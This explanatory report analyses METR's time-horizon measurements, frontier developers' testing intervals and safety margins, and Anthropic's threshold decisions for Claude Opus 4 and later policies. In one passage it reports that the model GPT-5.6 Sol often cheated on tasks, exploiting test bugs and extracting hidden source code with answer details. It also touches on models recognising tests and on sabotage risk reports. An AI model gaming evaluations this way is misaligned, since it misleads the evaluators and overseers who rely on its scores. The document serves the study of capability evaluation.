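In January METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228, and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Its 95% interval had run from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. It now runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours, which is narrower but still very wide.

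The estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones, though neither model had changed. METR had also switched to different testing software, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to chance.

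The choice of starting date has a larger effect on the trend:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The first figure for the revised tasks mixes old and new estimates, because METR kept the old ones for models from before 2023. All three rates cover much the same history, but they lead to very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, which is about five doublings beyond Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Counting from that model's release in November 2025, models would reach a 50% horizon of one month in July 2028 at the slowest rate, September 2027 at the middle one and February 2027 at the fastest.

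Some acceleration after 2023 seems likely, because it appears with both sets of tasks. The 89-day figure is weaker evidence because it covers a short period, includes part of the stretch where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were barely harder, and predates a correction that lowered the latest horizons. The difference affects more than forecasts, since some developers define thresholds by a rate of acceleration.

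METR made the correction on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. For a strong model that passes most tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.5 example above also predates the correction, but its slope is still representative, because the corrected figures for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, give almost the same slope.

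The human completion times are another source of error. METR's note estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

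METR leaves out people's failed attempts. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%, which makes sense because only about half of the human attempts on the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. No one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

### Running out of long tasks

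METR can measure a horizon well only if it has enough tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. None of its 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. By February 2026 this had become a serious problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

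A few tasks could also change the central estimate for Opus 4.6. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and when it left these out, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the model is better at this kind of work than at other long tasks, and its horizon depends on how much of that work METR includes.

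When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it gave the horizon only as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that level, the graded measure had in effect become a category, because models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours would both be reported as "at least 16 hours".

The two models would have been hard to tell apart on these tasks anyway. If both had Opus 4.5's slope, the first would pass about 53% of 16-hour tasks and the second about 68%. On ten such tasks, that is about five passes versus seven, a difference chance could easily produce or hide.

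With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model of June 2026, the result depended even more on how METR scored it. The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task didn't allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

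| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The choice of how to score cheating makes the highest value at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. That is about 13 months of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates and two and a half years at the slowest. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success is worse, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

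METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This judgement is sensible, but a trend is poor evidence that a new model hasn't departed from it, so the time horizon would have been most useful here.

### Is 50% the right bar?

Few people would hand important work to a system that fails half the time. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects both to the 50% success threshold and to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, although he praises the care put into the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the task lengths are much shorter at an 80% success rate.

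METR replies that the trend is nearly the same at either success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled every 204 days, against 207 for the 50% horizon. This answers the objection for the rate of progress, but not for the dates when models reach a given task length. With the slope of Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is more than three doublings behind the 50% horizon, so models would reach any given length at 80% between 10 and 22 months after reaching it at 50%, depending on the doubling time.

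Measuring time horizons at a much higher success rate isn't practical yet. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure reflects the shape of the curve more than anything METR observed.

The trend line may also overstate progress because it runs through record-setting models, and a model can set a record partly by luck. Suppose each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others. The highest-scoring of three equally good models would then look about 40% better than it is, and the highest-scoring of ten about 87% better. If companies went from releasing three such models to releasing ten, the record would rise by less than half a doubling even though the models were no better. That could distort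 a trend over a few months, but the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly six doublings.

The real bias is probably smaller, because Kwa and colleagues found that measurement errors are mostly shared between models. METR says it skips some models because they were too far behind at release to affect the trend. But it has also skipped some strong models for lack of capacity, and it warns against treating its page as a complete record. In the September 2026 copy, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no time horizon listed. Gaps like these make the next measured model look like a bigger step than it was.

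### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and an automatic check, and they don't require the model to work with anyone else. Witkin argues that because of this, and because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. This goes too far as a criticism of the trend, because when Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar pace. The criticism is stronger against treating a time horizon as the length of real work a model can do.

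When METR gave outside contractors problems from its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take an experienced colleague 7 to 24 minutes. The models' results matched the contractors' times, so METR advises readers to interpret time horizons as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, not someone who knows the project. METR (2026) also published a note in which one of the paper's main authors warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

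In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar criticism with newer data. He argues that the tasks AI completes in research inside OpenAI are much shorter than METR's chart implies, and that the length of task AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from extrapolating the chart. The first point is persuasive because these are the tasks that matter for automating research. The second is weaker because four or five months is less than two doublings even at METR's fastest rate, and the data come from a single company.

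METR's latest update addresses both the shortage of long tasks and the doubts about tidy ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives new results for public models, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

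In one of the new tasks, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. In another, they had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This second result is important because choosing what to measure is a large part of research. But each design was counted only as useful or not, so a count of zero doesn't show how close the models came to producing a useful one.

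## Testing at every fourfold increase in compute: intervals and safety margins

METR tests a model when it has the access and staff to do so. A developer that has promised to stop short of a certain level of ability needs a fixed schedule, because a model could pass that level between two tests. The developer has to decide in advance how often to test and how far below that level a result should trigger a warning. Anthropic (2023) set both in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published policy of its kind.

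### Anthropic's fourfold rule

The policy sorts models into AI safety levels, each with stricter security and deployment rules than the one below. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security measures in place.

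Anthropic planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It would track effective compute using measures such as loss on a test set.

Continuous testing was impractical because a serious test usually involves fine-tuning the model and can take a long time. Half-trained models are also hard to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

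The policy gives no reason for the number four. It suggests that higher safety levels may need a test at every doubling of compute, so four was probably a compromise between the effort of testing and the risk of an unexpected capability appearing between tests.

The compute rule requires a new test only after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a developer that had last tested a model like GPT-4 could train one with three times as much without the rule requiring another test. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed while the amount of training doubled, so the whole change could start and finish between two tests.

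The tests are also unevenly spread over a run. Suppose a developer trains a model for four months, adding effective compute at a constant rate, and the finished model has 16 times the effective compute of the last one it tested. The new model reaches four times the old level after one month, so the compute rule requires a test then and not again until the run ends three months later.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published three months after Anthropic's policy, set a shorter, twofold interval. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The table converts these intervals into time, using the low and high estimates of how fast effective compute grows (3.5 and 8 doublings a year).

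| Developer | First interval | Time between tests, slow growth | Time between tests, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 3.4 months | 1.5 months |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 6.9 months | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 8.9 months | 3.9 months |

At the slow rate, Anthropic's three-month rule would usually require a test well before the fourfold rule would, but at the fast rate both would require one at the same time.

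### How early the alarm has to go off

Let F be the effective compute at which a model reaches the feared level of ability, and A the effective compute at which the alarm goes off. In the worst case, a developer tests a model just below A, gets no alarm and carries on training. If the interval is k, the next test comes when the model has almost k times A. For the model to still be below the feared level at that point,

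k · A ≤ F, so A ≤ F / k

With a fourfold interval, the alarm therefore has to go off at a quarter of F or earlier.

This assumes perfect tests that take no time. Suppose weak elicitation makes a model look as if it had e times less effective compute than it has, and that training raises effective compute by a factor of g while the testers work. The condition becomes

A ≤ F / (k · e · g)

Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin, or "buffer", so that training could safely continue during the tests. Testing at every fourfold increase (k = 4) leaves a factor of 1.5 for e and g together. If training adds 20% during the tests (g = 1.2), e can be at most 1.25, so the testers have to draw out nearly everything the model can do.

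The safety margin has to be a minimum distance from the threshold. Google DeepMind researchers tentatively suggested an alarm for self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself) and estimated that a model that set it off would likely need at most a sixfold increase in compute to reach the threshold. That estimate would also fit a model that is almost there, so it isn't enough for a developer that tests at every sixfold increase, who needs to be confident that the model is at least a sixfold increase away.

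### Cheap gains after pre-training

A margin of 1.25 for elicitation looks small compared with the gains from post-training. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers behind the frontier, cites *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) on this point. The paper reviews techniques such as better prompting, tool use and fine-tuning, and expresses each gain as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

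One fivefold gain that the testers missed would raise the required margin to 4 × 5 × 1.2 = 24. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly addressed this by counting a model as level 3 if post-training would raise it to that level for less than 1% of its total training cost. But testers can only try the techniques they know, and others may discover better ones after the test.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, now that more of the gains in capability come from post-training. METR's template lists scores that show how large these gains can be in a sensitive field. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, GPT-4o scored 57.4%, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 73.1% and human experts scored 79%. On BioLP-Bench, a similar test, GPT-4o scored 20%, o1 scored 33% and the average expert scored 38.4%. On both tests, the reasoning model closed about 70% of the gap between GPT-4o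 and the experts. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train these models, so outsiders can't tell whether a fourfold rule would have required a test between them.

Tracking effective compute through the loss may not help either, because the loss doesn't reflect gains from written-out reasoning. A model's abilities could then improve a lot with no increase in measured effective compute, and only the three-month rule would trigger a test.

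### From a margin in compute to a test score

Testers see scores, so they have to work out which score corresponds to a sixfold margin. In Hu and colleagues' law, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor each time a model doubles in size. If the training text grows in proportion, each doubling in size takes four times as much computation. Suppose the feared level is a 50% success rate on some dangerous task. The score at which the alarm has to go off then depends heavily on that factor:

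| Safety margin | Alarm score if the factor is 0.7 | Alarm score if the factor is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 37% | 18% |
| 6-fold | 33% | 10% |
| 24-fold | 21% | 0.3% |

For the task that models learn slowly, an alarm set at a 21% success rate is enough even for the largest margin. For the task they learn quickly, the alarm would have to go off when a model succeeds about once in 290 attempts. A test with a few dozen attempts would nearly always show no successes at that rate. The developer also can't estimate the factor until it has several models that sometimes succeed, and by then the largest margin may already be gone.

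A large margin also has drawbacks. At 3.5 doublings a year, a sixfold margin triggers the alarm about nine months before models reach the dangerous level, and a 24-fold margin triggers it about 16 months before. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to pause training after an alarm unless the next level's security measures were ready. A developer with a 24-fold margin might therefore have to stop training, or pay for much stronger security, more than a year before models reached the dangerous level.

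### What Anthropic found after a year

Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. The delay hardly mattered for safety, because if ability doubles every four months, it grows by less than 2% in three days.

Anthropic also admitted two problems that bear more directly on the margin. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin it had promised, because its methods couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, which was probably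 a fair judgement about the models of 2024, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The new version of the policy kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month schedule to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods. Instead of using a fixed margin, the company now had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the model's results.

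The longer interval has a cost that the same kind of calculation can show. If ability doubles every T months, it grows over t months by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/T)

With T = 4, this gives 1.7 for a three-month interval and 2.8 for a six-month interval. If the feared level were a time horizon of 40 hours, the alarm would have to go off at about 24 hours with the shorter interval and 14 hours with the longer one, before any allowance for elicitation or testing time. The longer interval is worthwhile if the extra time lets testers narrow the elicitation gap by more than a factor of 1.7. This is plausible, since the rushed tests had left out techniques as basic as written reasoning. But the argument for the longer interval would have been stronger if Anthropic had also increased the numerical margin instead of dropping it.

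The safety margin must also cover measurement error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a central estimate of 12 hours would trigger neither alarm even though the true value could be above the feared level.

### What the policies require now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies with safety policies address how often they test. METR's template keeps both parts of the 2024 rule, with tests at a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months, but the leading developers have moved away from fixed compute intervals.

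Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months and sets no interval in compute. The report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as those from automated research. These are deadlines for publication, and Anthropic may well test more often.

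If AI progress speeds up, a testing schedule set in months allows more growth between tests. As an example of progress doubling in speed, Anthropic supposes that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. Tests under a fourfold rule would then automatically come twice as often, but under a six-month rule, effective compute would grow ninefold between reports instead of threefold. The separate analyses reduce this problem, though they depend on Anthropic first noticing that a new model is significantly more capable or risky.

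OpenAI now ties its tests mainly to stages of development. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High threshold, and during development for models that reach Critical. The second requirement only works if the company tests models before they are finished. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model had neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes evaluations of both models and safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Testing by stage matches the points where the company has to make a decision, but doesn't by itself limit how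 much a model can improve within one stage.

In the second version of its framework, released in 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold figure with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. This gives the company room to adapt, but outsiders can't tell whether a test is late.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, also has developers choose when to run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, so two companies can both follow it and test at very different intervals. Companies that sign the code must justify the trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, training computation, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses to answer, or what tools and permissions it has. Triggers of the last two kinds would catch gains that a rule based only on training computation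 misses. A developer could, for example, run new tests before letting a model reason ten times longer or giving it access to a company's network.

### Early-warning levels

Thorough tests of dangerous abilities can be slow. In an uplift study, for instance, some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it, and researchers compare the results. Automated benchmarks are much quicker but provide weaker evidence. Developers therefore often start with a quick test and run the thorough one only if the model does well. Anthropic gave the example of a simple multiple-choice test that would come before a more thorough evaluation. This is safe only if every dangerous model also does well on the quick test. The less certain developers are of that, the lower they have to set the score that triggers the thorough test.

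Google DeepMind's first framework included "early warning evaluations", each with a score at which a model may reach the threshold before the next round of tests. This score is the level A from the derivation above, expressed as a test result.

METR proposes that developers publish two benchmark levels for each dangerous ability. If a model scores below the lower level, the developer is confident that it hasn't reached the threshold. The upper level is the developer's best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. If a model scores between the two, the benchmarks can't show whether it has reached the threshold, and the developer needs better evidence. Publishing two levels is more honest than publishing one, because it shows how uncertain the link is between a score and real danger. It also lets outsiders see the margin and notice if a company later narrows it.

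A related safeguard in the EU code, as quoted in METR's comparison of company policies, requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company whose model reaches the highest tier therefore has to define another.

An alarm can prompt more safety work without stopping training. In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint", which here means a stage in its policy, not a saved copy of a model. When a model reaches this checkpoint, Anthropic runs further tests and speeds up its work on safeguards, but the model doesn't automatically need stronger ones. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first chose wouldn't by themselves justify level-3 protection. A false alarm of this kind is less disruptive, so it is easier to set the alarm to go off early.

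### Forecasting a crossing

If developers could predict when a model would cross a threshold, they could rely less on frequent tests. METR's template requires a forecast before each increase in scale. The developer uses test results and scaling laws to argue that the next round of training won't take the model past a threshold without the necessary safeguards, and an outside party has to approve the argument. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also planned to forecast a model's abilities before each training run, but only to inform its managers and board.

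Abilities that current models don't show at all are the hardest to predict, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict some of them in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Models that were fine-tuned on a task began to beat chance at a lower level of capability than models that weren't. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data, fitted a curve to how this starting point moved, and used the curve to predict when models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

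They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger open models were already known to succeed, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. Using only small models, they could in some cases accurately predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would do better than chance. That range just covers Anthropic's original interval but not the sixfold margin.

The method is promising for early warning because it can detect an ability before ordinary tests do. But it predicts when a model will start to beat chance, and that level of ability may be far below a dangerous one. It also requires training examples of the task. To test for help with biological weapons, a developer would have to collect dangerous material or use a harmless substitute, and the substitute might become easy for models at a different point.

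The EU code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or probabilities, but must explain their assumptions. The range may be wide even when a developer knows how much more effective compute the next tier requires. If it requires six times as much as the current model, the published growth rates imply that the developer will reach it in about four to nine months.

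## Claude Opus 4 and the thresholds Anthropic could not rule out

A developer may be able to forecast roughly when a model will reach a threshold, but it still has to judge each finished model. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't determine whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it applied the stronger safeguards anyway when it released the model.

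### The threshold and the tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It defines the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that can do this needs safeguards that meet Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. A model reaches level 4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Help comes in degrees, so "significantly" has no natural boundary, but Anthropic does measure it against a fixed baseline of what people could do with the tools of 2023.

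Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below the threshold, but a high score doesn't show that the model has crossed it. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It requires reliable success on realistic tasks and usually needs human participants, which makes it much harder to run. Most of the tests for Opus 4 were rule-out tests.

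The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Uplift is a group's average score divided by the control group's, and it was about 2.5 for Opus 4.

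| Test | Stated cut-off | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | experts' average of 22.1% | above | above |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | as good as experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
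| Four laboratory-skills tests | human level on all four | near it on three | reached on three |
| DNA-screening test | full success on at least one pathogen | not reached | not reached |

### Between a clear yes and a clear no

In the uplift trial, Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below the maximum of 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out the threshold, which was reasonable because the groups were small. With the control group at 25%, an uplift of 2.8 means an average score of 70%, only 7 points above what people with Opus 4 achieved, and each average has a stated margin of 13 points. If the two averages were at opposite ends of their ranges, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

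No model could have reached the upper cut-off, a fivefold uplift, in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also gave an alternative cut-off, a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore rule out that a model had crossed the capability threshold, but it may have been unable to confirm it.

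Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on the first virology task, but its 83% score was the best of five attempts. Its 72% on the second task is its success rate when given five tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, this would correspond to about 22% per try, and the cut-offs of 50% and 80% to about 13% and 28%. Counting the best of several tries is cautious, since someone who wants to cause harm can try again, but it overstates the danger if that person can't tell which try succeeded. Anthropic used this argument to treat the average as the fairer measure on another test, of creative biology, where Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when the testers took the best of 30 answers.

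Other results were less concerning. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons-knowledge questions than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had matched experts on 18 of them. Every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors. After questioning the model over three days, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside testers nevertheless thought Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

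Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were fairly close on several tests but ended up in different safety classes, which shows how much judgement went into the verdict. Like Opus 4, Sonnet 4 scored between the two lines on both virology tasks, which under Anthropic's rule requires further evaluation. On the second task it was less than nine points behind Opus 4. Anthropic still cleared it for level 2 because its uplift was well below 2.8 and the specialists saw little change from the previous model. The uplift trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker, though Anthropic didn't expect this to change the result.

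Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the tests supported the decision. The uplift trial and the virology tasks are enough to support Anthropic's claim that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The tests would be poor support for the stronger claim that the model had crossed it.

### From proving danger to failing to prove safety

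The decision followed from the 2024 policy, which replaced a pass mark on tests named in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that it made this change because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or set off an alarm far too early. When it activated the safeguards, Anthropic explained that the higher standard applies if the company can't make the argument, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

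Under the old logic, weak or ambiguous tests worked in favour of release. Under the new one they work in favour of safeguards, so the company has a reason to improve its tests. Whether this is the better rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the harm from leaving out safeguards that it needs, and c the cost of safeguards that it doesn't need. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when

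p · M > (1 − p) · c, so p > c / (c + M)

If M is 99 times as large as c, the safeguards are worth having once the probability passes 1%. Nobody could have put the probability for Opus 4 below 1% on the evidence in the table.

Using the safeguards would have had moderate drawbacks if Opus 4 didn't need them. They include classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers but sometimes block harmless ones. They also include more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, one of which limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also expected to learn from using them early, since it had already warned when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a future model might need them.

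By the same calculation, a more drastic response requires a higher probability. If a needless pause in training costs 50 times as much as needless safeguards, and M stays the same, the pause is worth it only when the probability is above about 34%. Being unable to rule out a capability would then not be enough to justify a pause. The standard worked well for Opus 4 partly because the safeguards were affordable.

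### When tests stop clearing models

A rule-out test is useful only while some models fail it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' 22.1% on the virology questions with images, so Anthropic considered that test saturated before testing Opus 4. Higher scores would show that models were improving, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to show that any of them fell below the threshold.

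When a test has no clear cut-off, testers can compare a new model with its predecessor, as Anthropic did on the creative biology test. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score only about 10%. Anthropic treated a score close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as weak evidence that Opus 4 was still below level 4. The two models scored 0.41 and 0.45, with margins of error of 0.08 to 0.10, so they looked about equal.

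In the system card, Anthropic warns that this reasoning can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. If each new model really gained 0.04, no comparison with the previous model would show a clear increase, but after five models the score would be 0.20 higher. Comparing every model with the same early one would reveal the rise. Anthropic rightly didn't count the result as strong evidence.

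Anthropic ran into similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research, then defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore applied part of the "cannot rule out" logic to this second field by promising to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

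### The policy of 2026

Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the lists of controls it had planned for future safety levels because it had found them too rigid. Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. It acknowledges a drawback, which is that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

Anthropic still uses the thresholds, but now to prompt those arguments. Two still cover weapons, now only chemical and biological ones, and Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known kinds of weapon, in nearly the same wording as in 2025, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

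Anthropic has already changed the meaning of the upper threshold. In February 2026 the threshold required significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and possible damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May it has required a model that can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could manage without one, and possible damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The change lowers the bar for damage and raises the bar for help. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing its leading specialist might have met the first wording and not the second. The new wording may still be reasonable, since missing expertise may well be the main obstacle, but verdicts from before and after May aren't directly comparable.

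Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic has to set out what its models can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. It also has to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold. In 2025, before the policy required such reports, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage people's work and asked METR to review it (Anthropic, 2025).

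Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its conclusions as matters of degree. One central claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four narrower claims, and in each it rates the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One is based on experience with earlier models, and another on a direct assessment of the new ones.

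Several pieces of weak evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each of four checks would miss a serious problem 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, all four could still miss it 30% of the time. A reader of a graded report therefore has to judge how far the pieces of evidence overlap, which is harder than checking a score against a threshold. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

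METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting. According to a heading in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. That finding would be hard to express as a pass or a fail.

### Thresholds on the speed of research

The threshold for automated research is harder to test than the ones for weapons, because part of it concerns a rate. Anthropic has changed it repeatedly:

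| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | two levels: AI automates entry-level research, or dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
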